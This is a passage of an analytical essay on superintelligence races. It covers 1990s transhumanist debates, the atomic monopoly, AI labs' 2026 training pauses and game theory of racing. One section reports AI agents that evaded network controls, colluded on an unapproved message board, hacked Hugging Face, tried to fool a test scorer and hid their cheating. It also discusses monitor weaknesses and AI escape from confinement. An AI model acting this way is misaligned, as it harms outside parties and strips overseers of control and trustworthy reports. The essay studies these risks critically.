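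den Otter feared AI so much because he thought a rational mind would want total control. Max More, the president of the Extropy Institute, answered den Otter that by this reasoning adults should keep children ignorant, since educated children become competitors. More didn't think total control was desirable even if he were the one who had it. He called omnipotence a fantasy for religions, and thought that even extremely powerful beings would gain from cooperation and exchange.

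den Otter replied that a superintelligence could build whatever extra minds it needed. Peers would therefore be worth nothing to it, and less than nothing once they used up resources or made hostile plans.

More was right that a powerful mind can gain from trade, but only if others have something it wants. A superintelligence might need people at first, while they still run the factories, but much less later. More didn't rely on trade alone. He wanted humans to deal with superintelligences from a position of strength, and he favoured improving human minds over building independent ones. He wrote that he wanted to "*become* something better" rather than be replaced by it.

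### A person who becomes something else

In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) thought that amplifying human intelligence was probably a much easier route to superhuman ability than building an AI from scratch, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems. The projects he suggested ranged from teams of people and programs at chess tournaments to direct links between brains and computers. He wanted researchers to take these projects as seriously as AI.

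Vinge had hoped to find that amplification was also clearly safer, but admitted he hadn't. Amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite", and humans evolved over millions of years to treat competition as deadly. A mind built from scratch might be much kinder. He therefore preferred amplification mostly because he thought it was more likely to work, and his view on safety was close to Yudkowsky's.

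If a human is to gain superhuman power first, somebody has to choose which one. On 25 March 1999, after den Otter rejected any superintelligence other than himself, Lorrey replied that someone has to be first, and that nobody would ever upload if everybody took that position. He proposed interviewing the candidates with lie detectors and voice stress analysers, and having them take something like an oath of office.

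Den Otter replied that Lorrey's interviews would catch only bad liars and openly unstable people. Dangerous candidates could trick the machine or bribe the examiners, and the rich and powerful might refuse to take part. He also asked who would decide what counted as ethical. His last objection was that the most altruistic person might become a genocidal Power after the change. This holds even if the lie detector is perfect, because the interviews could show only what the candidates were like as humans.

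This is just as much a problem for den Otter's preference for himself. In January 2000 Yudkowsky pointed out to him that if becoming a Power might erase someone's concern for others, it might also erase their concern for themselves. den Otter thought survival was the more durable goal, because altruism is useful only among peers. But a mind could survive without keeping anything den Otter would recognise as himself. Vinge had raised the same difficulty about anyone who lives forever, since such a mind must keep growing, and he asked "what fellow-feeling can it have with the soul that it was originally?"

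den Otter's proposal for simultaneous uploading was meant to avoid having to trust anyone. Yudkowsky, commenting on a passage by den Otter, wrote that the idea bordered on the absurd. By his dates, ordinary people wouldn't be able to upload until 2060, so den Otter would have to hold off nanowar for 45 years and AI for 40. den Otter answered that only the first wave mattered. That brought the figures down to 25 and 20 years, which he considered extremely hard but possible.

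In March 2000 den Otter also suggested that the group might stay equal if a simple computer program with no mind of its own ran the procedure. The program might put each person into a separate capsule and shoot the capsules into space, or put everyone into a single system where they could fight or merge. He had already conceded to Yudkowsky on 1 August 1999 that sooner or later it would be "every upload for himself".

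Even if it worked, the arrangement would protect the members from one another but do little for anybody else. den Otter argued that the kind uploads would defend ordinary humans and that the rest wouldn't risk a lethal conflict over them. That is plausible while the two sides are evenly matched, but an upload could upset the balance by copying itself. If a thousand people upload together and one doubles ten times while the others don't, that person's copies will outnumber everybody else.

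Hanson (1994) argued in *If Uploads Come First* that uploads who are willing to make many copies of themselves and live on low wages would soon make up most of the population. Human values would start to evolve again, and quickly. Goodwill could therefore disappear even if every upload stayed as kind as before, because the kind ones might make fewer copies. Hanson still thought that people would do better to accept uploads, or at worst tax them, than to try to delay them.

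den Otter did have a good idea for testing an upgrade in advance. An uploaded person could run a slowed-down copy of himself, try a change on the copy and adopt it only if the result looked good. Yudkowsky asked whether the copies would mind being killed off afterwards. Small, reversible steps are surely safer than a single leap, and nobody can take them with a biological brain. But den Otter also suggested surgically removing the copy's free will, and a copy altered like that would say little about how the original would behave.

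### Ten per cent against one per cent

Yudkowsky had called AI ten times the better bet because he put the chance of a kind AI at 10% and the chance that den Otter would be among the first to upload at 1%. But the two figures measure different things. A benevolent AI would presumably be kind to everyone, including den Otter, but the 1% leaves out the chance that a stranger uploads first and treats him well. Yudkowsky himself had said in an earlier message, quoted in his July reply to den Otter, that if the first uploads were charitable, it would be much safer to be in the second wave.

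If *u* is the chance that a stranger's upload would be kind, den Otter's chance of a good outcome from uploading is 1% + 99% × *u*, ignoring the danger of waiting until uploading works. The last column of the table assumes a 50% chance of surviving that wait.

| Chance a stranger's upload is kind (*u*) | Build an AI | Wait for uploading | Wait, if survival is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 1% | 0.5% |
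| 10% | 10% | 11% | 5% |
| 30% | 10% | 31% | 15% |

AI is ten times better only if it has some chance of being kind and a stranger's upload has none. Yudkowsky had told den Otter in March that if AI Powers were hostile, human ones almost certainly would be too. That puts *u* at roughly 10% or less. At exactly 10%, the two routes are about equal before counting the wait, and AI is about twice as good after counting it. If all superintelligences are selfish, as den Otter believed, the AI's chance of being kind would also be close to zero, and even a 1% chance would beat it.

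So Yudkowsky's case depended much more on the danger of waiting than on den Otter's poor chance of going first. That chance hardly matters to the rest of humanity, who need to know how the first superintelligence will treat them, whether or not it used to be human.

Yudkowsky's message also treated the 10% chance of a kind AI as fixed, even though he claimed in it to know how to program altruism into an AI. That knowledge would be useless if the odds were fixed. If more work could improve them, den Otter could have proposed waiting for a better AI instead of for uploading. Suppose twenty more years of work would raise the chance of a kind AI from 10% to 30%. The wait would then be worthwhile as long as humanity had more than a one-in-three chance of surviving it.

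Neither man seriously considered trying to make AI kinder. Den Otter did notice that researchers like Yudkowsky could change the odds of AI arriving before enhanced humans by choosing what to work on, but he didn't suggest that they work on this.

### People who keep the AI under their direction

A group might instead stay human and use a superhuman AI as a tool. These winners are easier to judge beforehand than an AI or an upload, because they have a track record and colleagues who know them. They might still abuse their power, as would-be rulers have before. But their character matters only as long as the AI does what they want.

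According to Vinge, Drexler thought people could confine a superhuman machine and safely examine what it produced. Vinge disagreed, and asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Each hour would give the prisoner the equivalent of more than a century to plan an escape. He also thought strict rules built into the machine would make it less capable, so competitors would prefer machines without them.

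An incident in the summer of 2026 gave some evidence on whether developers direct their AI systems. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company meant to keep the AI agents in these tests off the internet. The agents got around the controls, exchanged messages without permission, and broke into some research systems at OpenAI and some systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and wrote that AI agents could now take "dangerous actions that no human directed".

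Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI for the research organisation METR and report their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. According to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), about 1,200 agents used an unapproved message board to help one another cheat, and 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their most common reason for joining was to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Most had already obtained an answer by cheating but believed the scorer would reject it. OpenAI says that its scorer didn't make that check, so the agents gained nothing by going on.

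The people in charge learned of this late. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs. One team had seen agents using a message board in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related failure in July didn't understand its significance. OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the break-in. For more than a week, then, the people at OpenAI believed they were directing their AI when they were not.

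The incident is good evidence that training can produce behaviour developers didn't intend, since nobody at OpenAI wanted its agents to attack another company. OpenAI found that complicated cheating had become more common during one of the main model's training runs, and that the training had reinforced it. Developers can reward only what they can measure, and a system may learn to get the reward in ways they never wanted. This is one way *c*, the chance that the builders' intentions carry over, can be lower than they expect.

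The agents don't seem to have wanted to hurt anyone. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own report: the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Greenblatt says the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, though many looked for ways to hide their cheating from the scorer.

But some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and passwords for the group. den Otter had expected a superintelligence to seek control so that it could survive. These agents sought a little control only to pass a test, so a system doesn't need selfish goals to seek more power than its developers gave it. The agents also cooperated, as More had thought powerful minds would, by dividing up work and offering each other help, but this did nothing for Hugging Face, which had no part in the exchange.

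The agents didn't all behave the same way. According to OpenAI, some reasoned that the attack was probably unauthorised. One hesitated over the harm the attack might do, and another then told it to proceed, setting a six-minute deadline. On the LessWrong page for the *Brief independent investigation*, a reader quotes an agent that called the activity malicious and refused to take part. Most of the agents ran on one model, so the one that refused was probably running the same model as many that attacked. Anyone who had tested only that agent would have judged the others far too favourably.

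None of this settles how a superintelligence would behave. OpenAI had reduced the usual safeguards and told the agents to break into software. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved, and nearly all the tasks that the agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Such conditions encourage cheating, so the incident is weak evidence of how often AI systems misbehave in ordinary work. The failure of these controls also doesn't prove Vinge's claim that no confinement can work.

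Some of these agents already understood that they were probably exceeding their instructions, but carried on. A more intelligent system might understand much better what its developers wanted, which would help if it wanted to comply. If it didn't, its greater intelligence would make it much harder to catch.

The problem seems to go beyond one bad week. California has sued OpenAI over the incident. According to Sài Gòn Giải Phóng's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, the state alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 cases of losing control of agents during tests, 27 of which it had made public. The cases may vary greatly in seriousness. OpenAI has also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a newer model that didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

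The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions METR wants investigators to answer after such incidents, including whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Researchers can partly answer that question by testing the same models under different conditions. It would be much harder to answer for a superintelligence, which might recognise the test and behave well until it was over.

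## What those in the lead have done, from the atomic monopoly to the AI laboratories

Nobody can find out in advance what a superintelligence would do with a lead, but we know something of how governments and companies have behaved when they led in dangerous technologies. A benevolent winner would have to restrain both itself and everyone else, and it may manage only one of these. If a company stops work to be careful, for instance, its rivals may overtake it.

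### Four years with the only atomic bombs

The American atomic monopoly was perhaps the clearest lead any country has held in a decisive weapon. It began with the first atomic bomb test in July 1945 and lasted until the Soviet test of 29 August 1949.

The United States first offered to give up the bomb, on conditions. In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson and a panel of advisers under David Lilienthal proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could make material for bombs. National governments would keep only harmless nuclear work, so a state that seized a plant would give the others a clear warning.

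In June the financier Bernard Baruch presented a stricter version to the United Nations. Under the Baruch Plan, countries that broke the rules would face swift punishment, and no great power could use its Security Council veto to escape it. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of the ones it had, but only once the system of control was working.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would first ban atomic bombs and destroy existing ones within three months. They would arrange controls afterwards, and the veto would stay. Soviet leaders thought the American plan would let foreigners inspect their factories while the United States could still bomb them, and the Americans did not want to give up their bombs in return for a promise that nobody could yet check. On 30 December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American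 plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan never took effect because it needed Soviet consent.

The United States kept building atomic bombs while it negotiated. It exploded two at Bikini Atoll in July 1946, during the talks, and in August Congress cut off atomic cooperation even with Britain, which had helped develop the weapon. The stockpile grew from about nine bombs in mid-1946 to about fifty two years later.

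But the United States did not use its bombs to stop the Soviet programme, although some people urged it to. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote in early 1946 that a realistic America would destroy the atomic plants of any country it didn't fully trust. The philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted the West to threaten Moscow with war if it refused international control. President Truman did neither, even when Soviet forces blockaded Berlin in 1948, and in 1950 he publicly rejected preventive war.

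Truman may have had moral objections to attacking the Soviet Union, but it is hard to say how much credit he deserves for holding back, because an attack might not have worked. In May 1949 a committee of American officers studied the existing plan to bomb 70 Soviet cities and concluded that it would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent but would not by itself make the country surrender. The Soviet army could still have overrun much of Western Europe.

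The Americans also tried to hold others back by buying up uranium. From 1944 they and the British secured as much of the world's good ore as they could, and Groves expected a shortage to delay the Soviet Union for many years. But Soviet geologists and prisoners then found and mined enough ore in Central Asia, East Germany and Czechoslovakia.

Within two weeks of Hiroshima, Stalin put his security chief in charge of a crash programme to build an atomic bomb. Spies such as the physicist Klaus Fuchs supplied details of the American design, and the first Soviet bomb was a close copy of the one dropped on Nagasaki. Spying probably saved a year or two, but Soviet scientists still had to build the reactors and plants. In July 1949 the CIA thought the most probable date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953, but the Soviet Union tested one eight weeks later.

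Several of the six conditions for a restraining winner therefore failed. The lead ran out before the United States had enough bombs to act on it with confidence. Its intelligence agencies knew that a Soviet project existed but badly misjudged its progress. The United States also had no way to stop the project without starting a major war. The Soviet Union didn't strike first, so that condition held, but it responded to the monopoly by working faster. The condition that the winner's goals survive its own transformation didn't apply, because President Truman underwent no such transformation.

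Holding back rivals was in some ways easier during the American atomic monopoly than it would be with AI. The American lead lasted 49 months, whereas the leading AI companies are usually a few months apart. The United States had only one serious rival, and bomb factories are large. The American government could also have ordered an attack, which no company can lawfully do. The attempt to corner the uranium supply failed, and attempts to keep advanced chips from competitors may also fail, though chips are much harder to make than uranium ore is to mine.

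The comparison between atomic weapons and AI is weakest on how a lead grows. Owning an atomic bomb didn't help anyone design the next one in half the time. If AI systems take over AI research, a small lead might become a large one before rivals can respond. We can't learn from the atomic case how often that will happen, but it does show that the sole owner of a terrifying weapon doesn't necessarily control other people's laboratories.

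### What AI companies promised to do

AI companies made their promises before anybody had a decisive lead, which is the right time to make them. OpenAI's charter of April 2018 promised that OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project that came close to building AGI first. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

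If every developer kept such a promise, the race would end at the moment it became most dangerous. The runner-up would be helping the front runner, so it could no longer force the front runner to cut its precautions. But OpenAI kept the right to decide which rivals were careful enough and how close they were.

OpenAI appears never to have used the clause. The charter was still in circulation in September 2026, when *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026), a report on the launch of OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, linked to it and quoted its definition of AGI. At the press briefing, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era". If he was right, OpenAI thinks it got there first, and it has no rival left to assist. Otherwise, the obvious candidate seems to be Anthropic, whose models are about level with OpenAI's, but OpenAI is still competing with it as hard as ever.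 According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI promoted its next model in November partly by saying that it beat Anthropic's best at multistep professional work.

AI companies have also promised to halt their own development work if dangerous abilities appear before the safeguards do. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists this commitment among the elements that companies' policies share. Anthropic led the way in 2023, when it pledged in its first Responsible Scaling Policy to pause the training of more powerful models whenever its safety measures fell behind them.

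Anthropic dropped that pledge in version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. The new version relies on published safety plans and regular risk reports. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic reasoned that if only careful developers stopped, careless ones would set the pace.

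That is a serious argument, and Yudkowsky used much the same one in 2000. But it makes the promise weakest when the race is closest, which is when the 2013 model predicts a front runner will take the fewest precautions. Anthropic also decides for itself whether its lead is significant. In Gan's model, a company that slows down alone still reduces the risk, though much less than a common rule would.

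OpenAI had a firmer rule on paper. Its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 requires adequate safeguards during development for any model that reaches the "Critical" level of a dangerous ability, even if the company never plans to release the model. OpenAI had to apply this rule in August 2026.

### The pauses of 2026

The year's best-known pauses began after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. The dates and scope below are as the companies gave them.

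| Company | What it stopped | When | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | announced 18 August | two weeks |
| OpenAI | its largest planned reinforcement learning run | still on hold on 18 August | not stated |
| Anthropic | its riskier reinforcement learning environments | announced 31 August | several weeks |
| OpenAI | training its most capable models, and running them internally with tools | 20 September to 1 October | 11 days |
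| OpenAI | the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | late September | for good; a successor came out on 17 November |
| Anthropic | pretraining of its next model | November to January | at least six weeks |

(Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from an enormous body of data. Reinforcement learning comes later and rewards the model for doing tasks well.)

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the August pauses to the break-in and to early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level in hacking. The company paused many of its Astra projects until it could move them into more secure systems, and said the work had brought "great cost and delays". Monitoring alone now used roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models.

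So the written rule does seem to have made a difference, but the pauses were partial. According to Fortune (2026), smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued. OpenAI launched Astra on 3 September, sixteen days after announcing the pause. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model never went beyond its authorised target in a new test based on the Hugging Face incident, while an earlier model without its usual safeguards did so 48% of the time.

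Less than three weeks later, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and the company stopped again. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems during the pause, and they found previously unknown flaws that let them reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed these and resumed on 1 October. It now trains its most advanced models with no connection to the live internet, using stored copies of web pages instead.

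The public learned on 23 October that training had restarted three weeks earlier. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, had reported several further weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the groups had not verified the fixes.

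OpenAI probably gave up more by shelving the release. It had a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, and held the model back because it wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization", as Bloomberg quotes the company. Customers waited nearly two months for GPT-6.2 instead. A company that cared only about the next quarter's results would surely have been tempted to release Astra with a warning.

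OpenAI made all these decisions after something had gone wrong or a test had raised an alarm, but Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had prompted his company's latest delay. He announced in late November that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model to improve the model's alignment and guard it better against theft. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety work from the teams that make models more capable, and that it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

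*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. On his figures, it is half of a three-month lead. The pause will set Anthropic back by less than six weeks, because smaller experiments continued and will win back some of the lost time, according to *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026). Anthropic paused even though its February policy didn't obviously require any delay when its lead was so small.

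As a second measure, Amodei announced that after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on making later models more capable. If AI systems come to do most AI research, using a new model this way is the step that could turn a small lead into a decisive one. The wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei himself recommends, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026). Safety research is exempt, and Anthropic decides what counts as safety research.

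A critic at the blog Tech Trenches, in *Same Song, New Ticker*, asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know that the delay happened. Outsiders never saw the original November date and will not see training begin. Anthropic had also told investors, in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, that the delay was a risk to the business. After its shares began trading on 19 November, it presented the same delay to the public as leadership on safety.

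The prospectus makes the November announcement look like good publicity for old news. But a company that lies in a prospectus can get into serious legal trouble, so the critic believes that Anthropic did move something. For the same reason, I put more weight on the prospectus than on the essay.

### What the rivals did meanwhile

None of the pauses stopped the other company from releasing models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after OpenAI stopped training. It released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, when OpenAI had still not replaced GPT-6.1. OpenAI then released GPT-6.2 during Anthropic's delay.

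These dates are weaker evidence than they look, because a model released in September finished most of its training earlier. We can't tell from them whether either company sped up its research when it saw the other stop, but there is no sign that either waited. Within hours of Amodei announcing his delay, Brockman and Altman published their own essay. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, they proposed shared safety standards and evolving limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. They don't seem to have matched his delay.

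Both companies had stopped some training in August. The simpler explanation is that both had just discovered their own models breaking into other organisations' systems, rather than that one was following the other. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the world needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic delayed its first Claude model by roughly six months because it wasn't sure how safe the technology was. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, before the public could use Claude, and the commercial race began without Anthropic. In 2026 Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June. Amodei later wrote, in a post that Tech Trenches quotes, that this probably gave up "a significant chunk" of a lead of several months. Anthropic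 seems to have lost ground both times, and its main rival did not slow down in return.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a different way to influence rivals, a "Race to the Top" in which a company shows that a careful practice is possible and lets competition spread it. When people choose Anthropic over another employer because of such a practice, Amodei asks them to tell the employer they turned down why. He says other companies then become much more interested in the practice. He also says the term does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI, which was more or less Yudkowsky's plan in 2000.

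The best example so far is probably the outside evaluators who now work inside the companies. Anthropic committed to admitting them in September, and OpenAI followed. But Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that the evaluators have not received the full access promised, partly because the companies have trade secrets to protect. He also notes that a company that races to stay in front so that others will copy its safety practices encourages them to race as well. Amodei admits this tension. A practice that takes a few desks and some awkward meetings can spread by example, but one that uses up six weeks of a three-month lead seems much harder to spread.

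A leader that slows down may also slow its followers, even without persuading them to. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models, published ideas and stolen secrets. If American companies held new models back for another six months, their Chinese followers would be learning from material six months older, and the gap might hardly change. Limits on the computing power that American companies use would shrink their lead more, though probably not eliminate it.

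This is the most encouraging possibility for a leader that wants to slow the whole field, but it works only on competitors that are following, and OpenAI and Anthropic are close enough to manage without each other. The time it gains is also limited. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far more than the American lead over China.

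### How much weight the record can bear

Those in the lead have restrained themselves more than a cynic would expect, but they have done poorly at restraining others. The United States didn't bomb the Soviet Union, OpenAI discarded a finished release, and Anthropic delayed a major training run that its own policy apparently allowed. However, the Soviet Union sped up its atomic programme in response to the American monopoly. After the AI companies' pauses, others copied some practices that required little sacrifice but, as far as anyone can see, none that required a lot.

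There is only one atomic monopoly to learn from, and the recent pauses took place over a few months at two American companies, both under pressure from investors, courts and politicians. The pauses aren't independent either, since one summer's incidents led to most of them. Nearly all the details come from the companies, which chose what to stop, measured how long each pause lasted and decided when it was safe to start again. Developers that announced nothing may have slowed down quietly or not at all.

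OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, spoke in August of an "incredible feeling of urgency" to prepare for the same developments happening elsewhere, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI paused training twice, once for two weeks and once for 11 days. Neither pause was long enough to show whether a leader would stay stopped while a rival overtook it.

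## Agreement, deterrence and shared development as alternatives to a winner

A developer that stops on its own may lose its lead to a rival. If all the developers stopped together, nobody would fall behind, and nobody would need a benevolent winner to hold the others back. This is easier to arrange if each developer would gladly stop once it was sure the others had, and harder if it would see a chance to get ahead.

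### When waiting becomes the better choice

Suppose two developers can each wait or race. If racing carries no danger, each one scores as follows.

| | Rival waits | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 6 | 0 |
| Race | 10 | 4 |

Each side scores higher by racing, whatever its rival does. It gets 10 instead of 6 if the rival waits, and 4 instead of 0 if the rival races. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both race and get 4 each, when they could have had 6 each by waiting. Promises to wait don't solve the problem, because each side would gain by breaking its promise while the other kept to it.

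Now suppose that if anyone races, there is a 20% chance of a disaster that leaves each side with a score of −20. A lone racer's expected score is then 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. The other scores change in the same way.

| | Rival waits | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 6 | −4 |
| Race | 4 | −0.8 |

A developer now does better to wait if it expects its rival to wait. If it expects its rival to race, it should still race, because racing gives it a payoff of −0.8 and waiting gives it −4. This is a trust dilemma. Neither side would cheat if it believed the other was keeping its word, but either may race out of fear that the other will.

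If the chance of disaster is *p*, a lone racer's expected payoff is 10 − 30*p*. When *p* exceeds about 13%, that payoff falls below 6 and the prisoner's dilemma becomes a trust dilemma.

Even then, a developer should wait only if it is confident enough that its rival will wait too. If the rival waits with probability *q*, then at a 20% risk waiting is worth 6*q* − 4(1 − *q*) and racing is worth 4*q* − 0.8(1 − *q*), so waiting is better when *q* is above about 62%. The table shows how high *q* must be at other levels of risk.

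| Chance of disaster if anyone races | Confidence needed before waiting makes sense |
|---|---|
| 10% | no amount is enough |
| 15% | 87% |
| 20% | 62% |
| 30% | 36% |
| 50% | 15% |

So the more dangerous racing is, the less the two sides need to trust each other. But the scores are invented, and the risk level at which the prisoner's dilemma ends depends on them. If a lone winner got 15 instead of 10, it would end at 26%.

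### Is AI a trust dilemma?

In *AI Is Not an Arms Race*, a 2023 essay for Time, Katja Grace argues that the arms race comparison is too simple. Somebody can win an ordinary arms race, but the winner of an AI race may be the AI itself, so a competitor can lose by rushing. She compares AI development to a crowd standing on thin ice with riches on the far shore. They could all reach the riches by stepping carefully, but one person decides to sprint because he fears someone else might, and he thinks he would do it more carefully.

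Grace also asks how much the danger rises when another party speeds up. In the example above it doesn't rise at all, since one racer is as dangerous as two. But suppose each racer adds a separate 20% risk, so that two together carry 36%. If both race, each can expect −4.64, which is worse than the −4 it would get by waiting while the other races. Waiting is then the best choice whatever the rival does, and nobody needs an agreement. This is true whenever a second racer would push the total risk above about 33%.

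Grace had surveyed more than 550 AI researchers the year before, and nearly half of them put the chance of an extremely bad outcome from high-level machine intelligence at 10% or more. That is close to the 13% turning point, but the researchers were estimating the danger of the technology, not how much a race adds to it.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts, for the sake of argument, two assumptions made by people who want the United States to race. The first is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. The second is that states understand this and want above all to survive. It argues that if both are true, the race is extremely dangerous in three ways.

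The first danger is war, because a nuclear power that expects to lose its deterrent has good reason to attack the project before it is finished. The leader could avoid this if its rivals hadn't noticed what was at stake, but then there would be no race to win. It could try to hide the project, but the project would probably be too big. Or its rivals might hold off because they expected to win themselves, in which case the race would be close and the leader would have no time to be careful.

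The builders could also lose control of the AI, because, as Scott Alexander pointed out, improvement rapid enough to produce a decisive lead leaves little time to correct it. If they kept control, they would be well placed to stage a coup, which might end the democracy they were racing to protect.

A state with an 80% chance of getting past each of these three dangers would have only about a 50% chance of getting past all of them. Katzke and Futerman assign mutual restraint a value of 10 for each side, winning a race alone 2, a shared race 1 and losing 0. (Read by the usual convention, their printed table swaps the 2 and the 0.) With these values, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will. But someone who believes in racing wouldn't agree that winning is worth only a fifth as much as mutual restraint.

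The argument works well against people who hold both assumptions but less well against those who don't, and rivals may disagree about the risk. Suppose one side puts the chance of disaster at 20% and the other puts it at 10%. The optimist thinks a lone racer can expect a payoff of 7, so it races whatever the other side does. The cautious side knows this and races too, because that is its best reply. One optimist is therefore enough to cause a race, even if the other side thinks racing is a terrible idea.

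This kind of disagreement exists within the United States as well as between it and China. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September 2026 that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (quoted in Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). Two months later, President Trump told a summit in Shenzhen that the technology was "almost completely good" (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*).

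A government can also understand the danger and still race. Katzke and Futerman imagine an American government that sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it otherwise. If the government considers a Chinese victory as bad as human extinction, it goes ahead. An agreement would change that decision only if it cut China's chance of building superintelligence to below 10%.

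The scores are different again for companies. Grace points out that most people don't much care whether Meta beats Microsoft, but researchers and investors may care a great deal. A company may also count only its own losses from a disaster, as the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's models do. If the loss in the example were 5 instead of 20, the turning point would rise from 13% to 27%. Two governments could therefore be in a trust dilemma while their own companies were in a prisoner's dilemma. The companies would then need rules, while the governments might need only reassurance.

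The hardest objection to *The Manhattan Trap* may be that nobody knows where the race for superintelligence begins. Katzke and Futerman say a state can pursue a general technological advantage without joining that race. But a company that trains a slightly better model to keep its customers also moves towards superintelligence, and if everyone advances only in small steps, no single step looks like breaking an agreement.

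### Giving the technology up

In a 2000 *Wired* essay, Bill Joy proposed relinquishment, a decision not to develop a technology at all. He wanted people to limit the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, because anyone with that knowledge might do enormous harm without rare materials or large factories. He cited the precedent of biological weapons, which the United States gave up on its own before most countries signed a treaty against them. He thought inspectors would have to check private companies as well as armies, and he asked scientists to adopt a code of conduct and report colleagues who broke it.

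The precedent is less encouraging than Joy made it sound. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 biological weapons treaty, which had no inspections, and then ran a huge secret programme for years. The United States could give up biological weapons because it had nuclear weapons and didn't think it needed biological ones. A country would find it much harder to give up a technology that it thought would let a rival rule the world.

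Drexler had argued against this approach fourteen years earlier, in *Engines of Creation*. A country that stopped its research would only pass the lead to another. A worldwide ban would need inspectors who could find small laboratories anywhere, and would also sacrifice the medical and economic benefits he hoped for. Yudkowsky added that a ban would mostly discourage the people conscientious enough to obey it.

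Both men were thinking of a technology that a small team could finish. Their objection is very strong where that is true, because a single holdout undoes everyone else's sacrifice. It is weaker for AI in 2026, which needs so much money and so many chips that few organisations can compete. The commentator who writes as Alberto goes further in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* and thinks that two American companies dominate the frontier. A ban would at first have to bind a few governments and perhaps a dozen companies, rather than every laboratory on Earth.

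Many people who fear AI would still refuse to give it up for good because that would mean losing its benefits. A ban that lasts only until somebody can show that the technology is safe would sacrifice fewer of those benefits than Joy's version, but the signatories would have to agree on what evidence of safety is sufficient.

### What inspectors can see

States agree to control weapons less often than one might expect, given how much they would save. Katzke and Futerman adopt an explanation from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman. An inspection has to reveal enough to prove that a state is complying, but not so much that it exposes the state to attack. Often no inspection can meet both conditions, so the states keep paying for an arms race.

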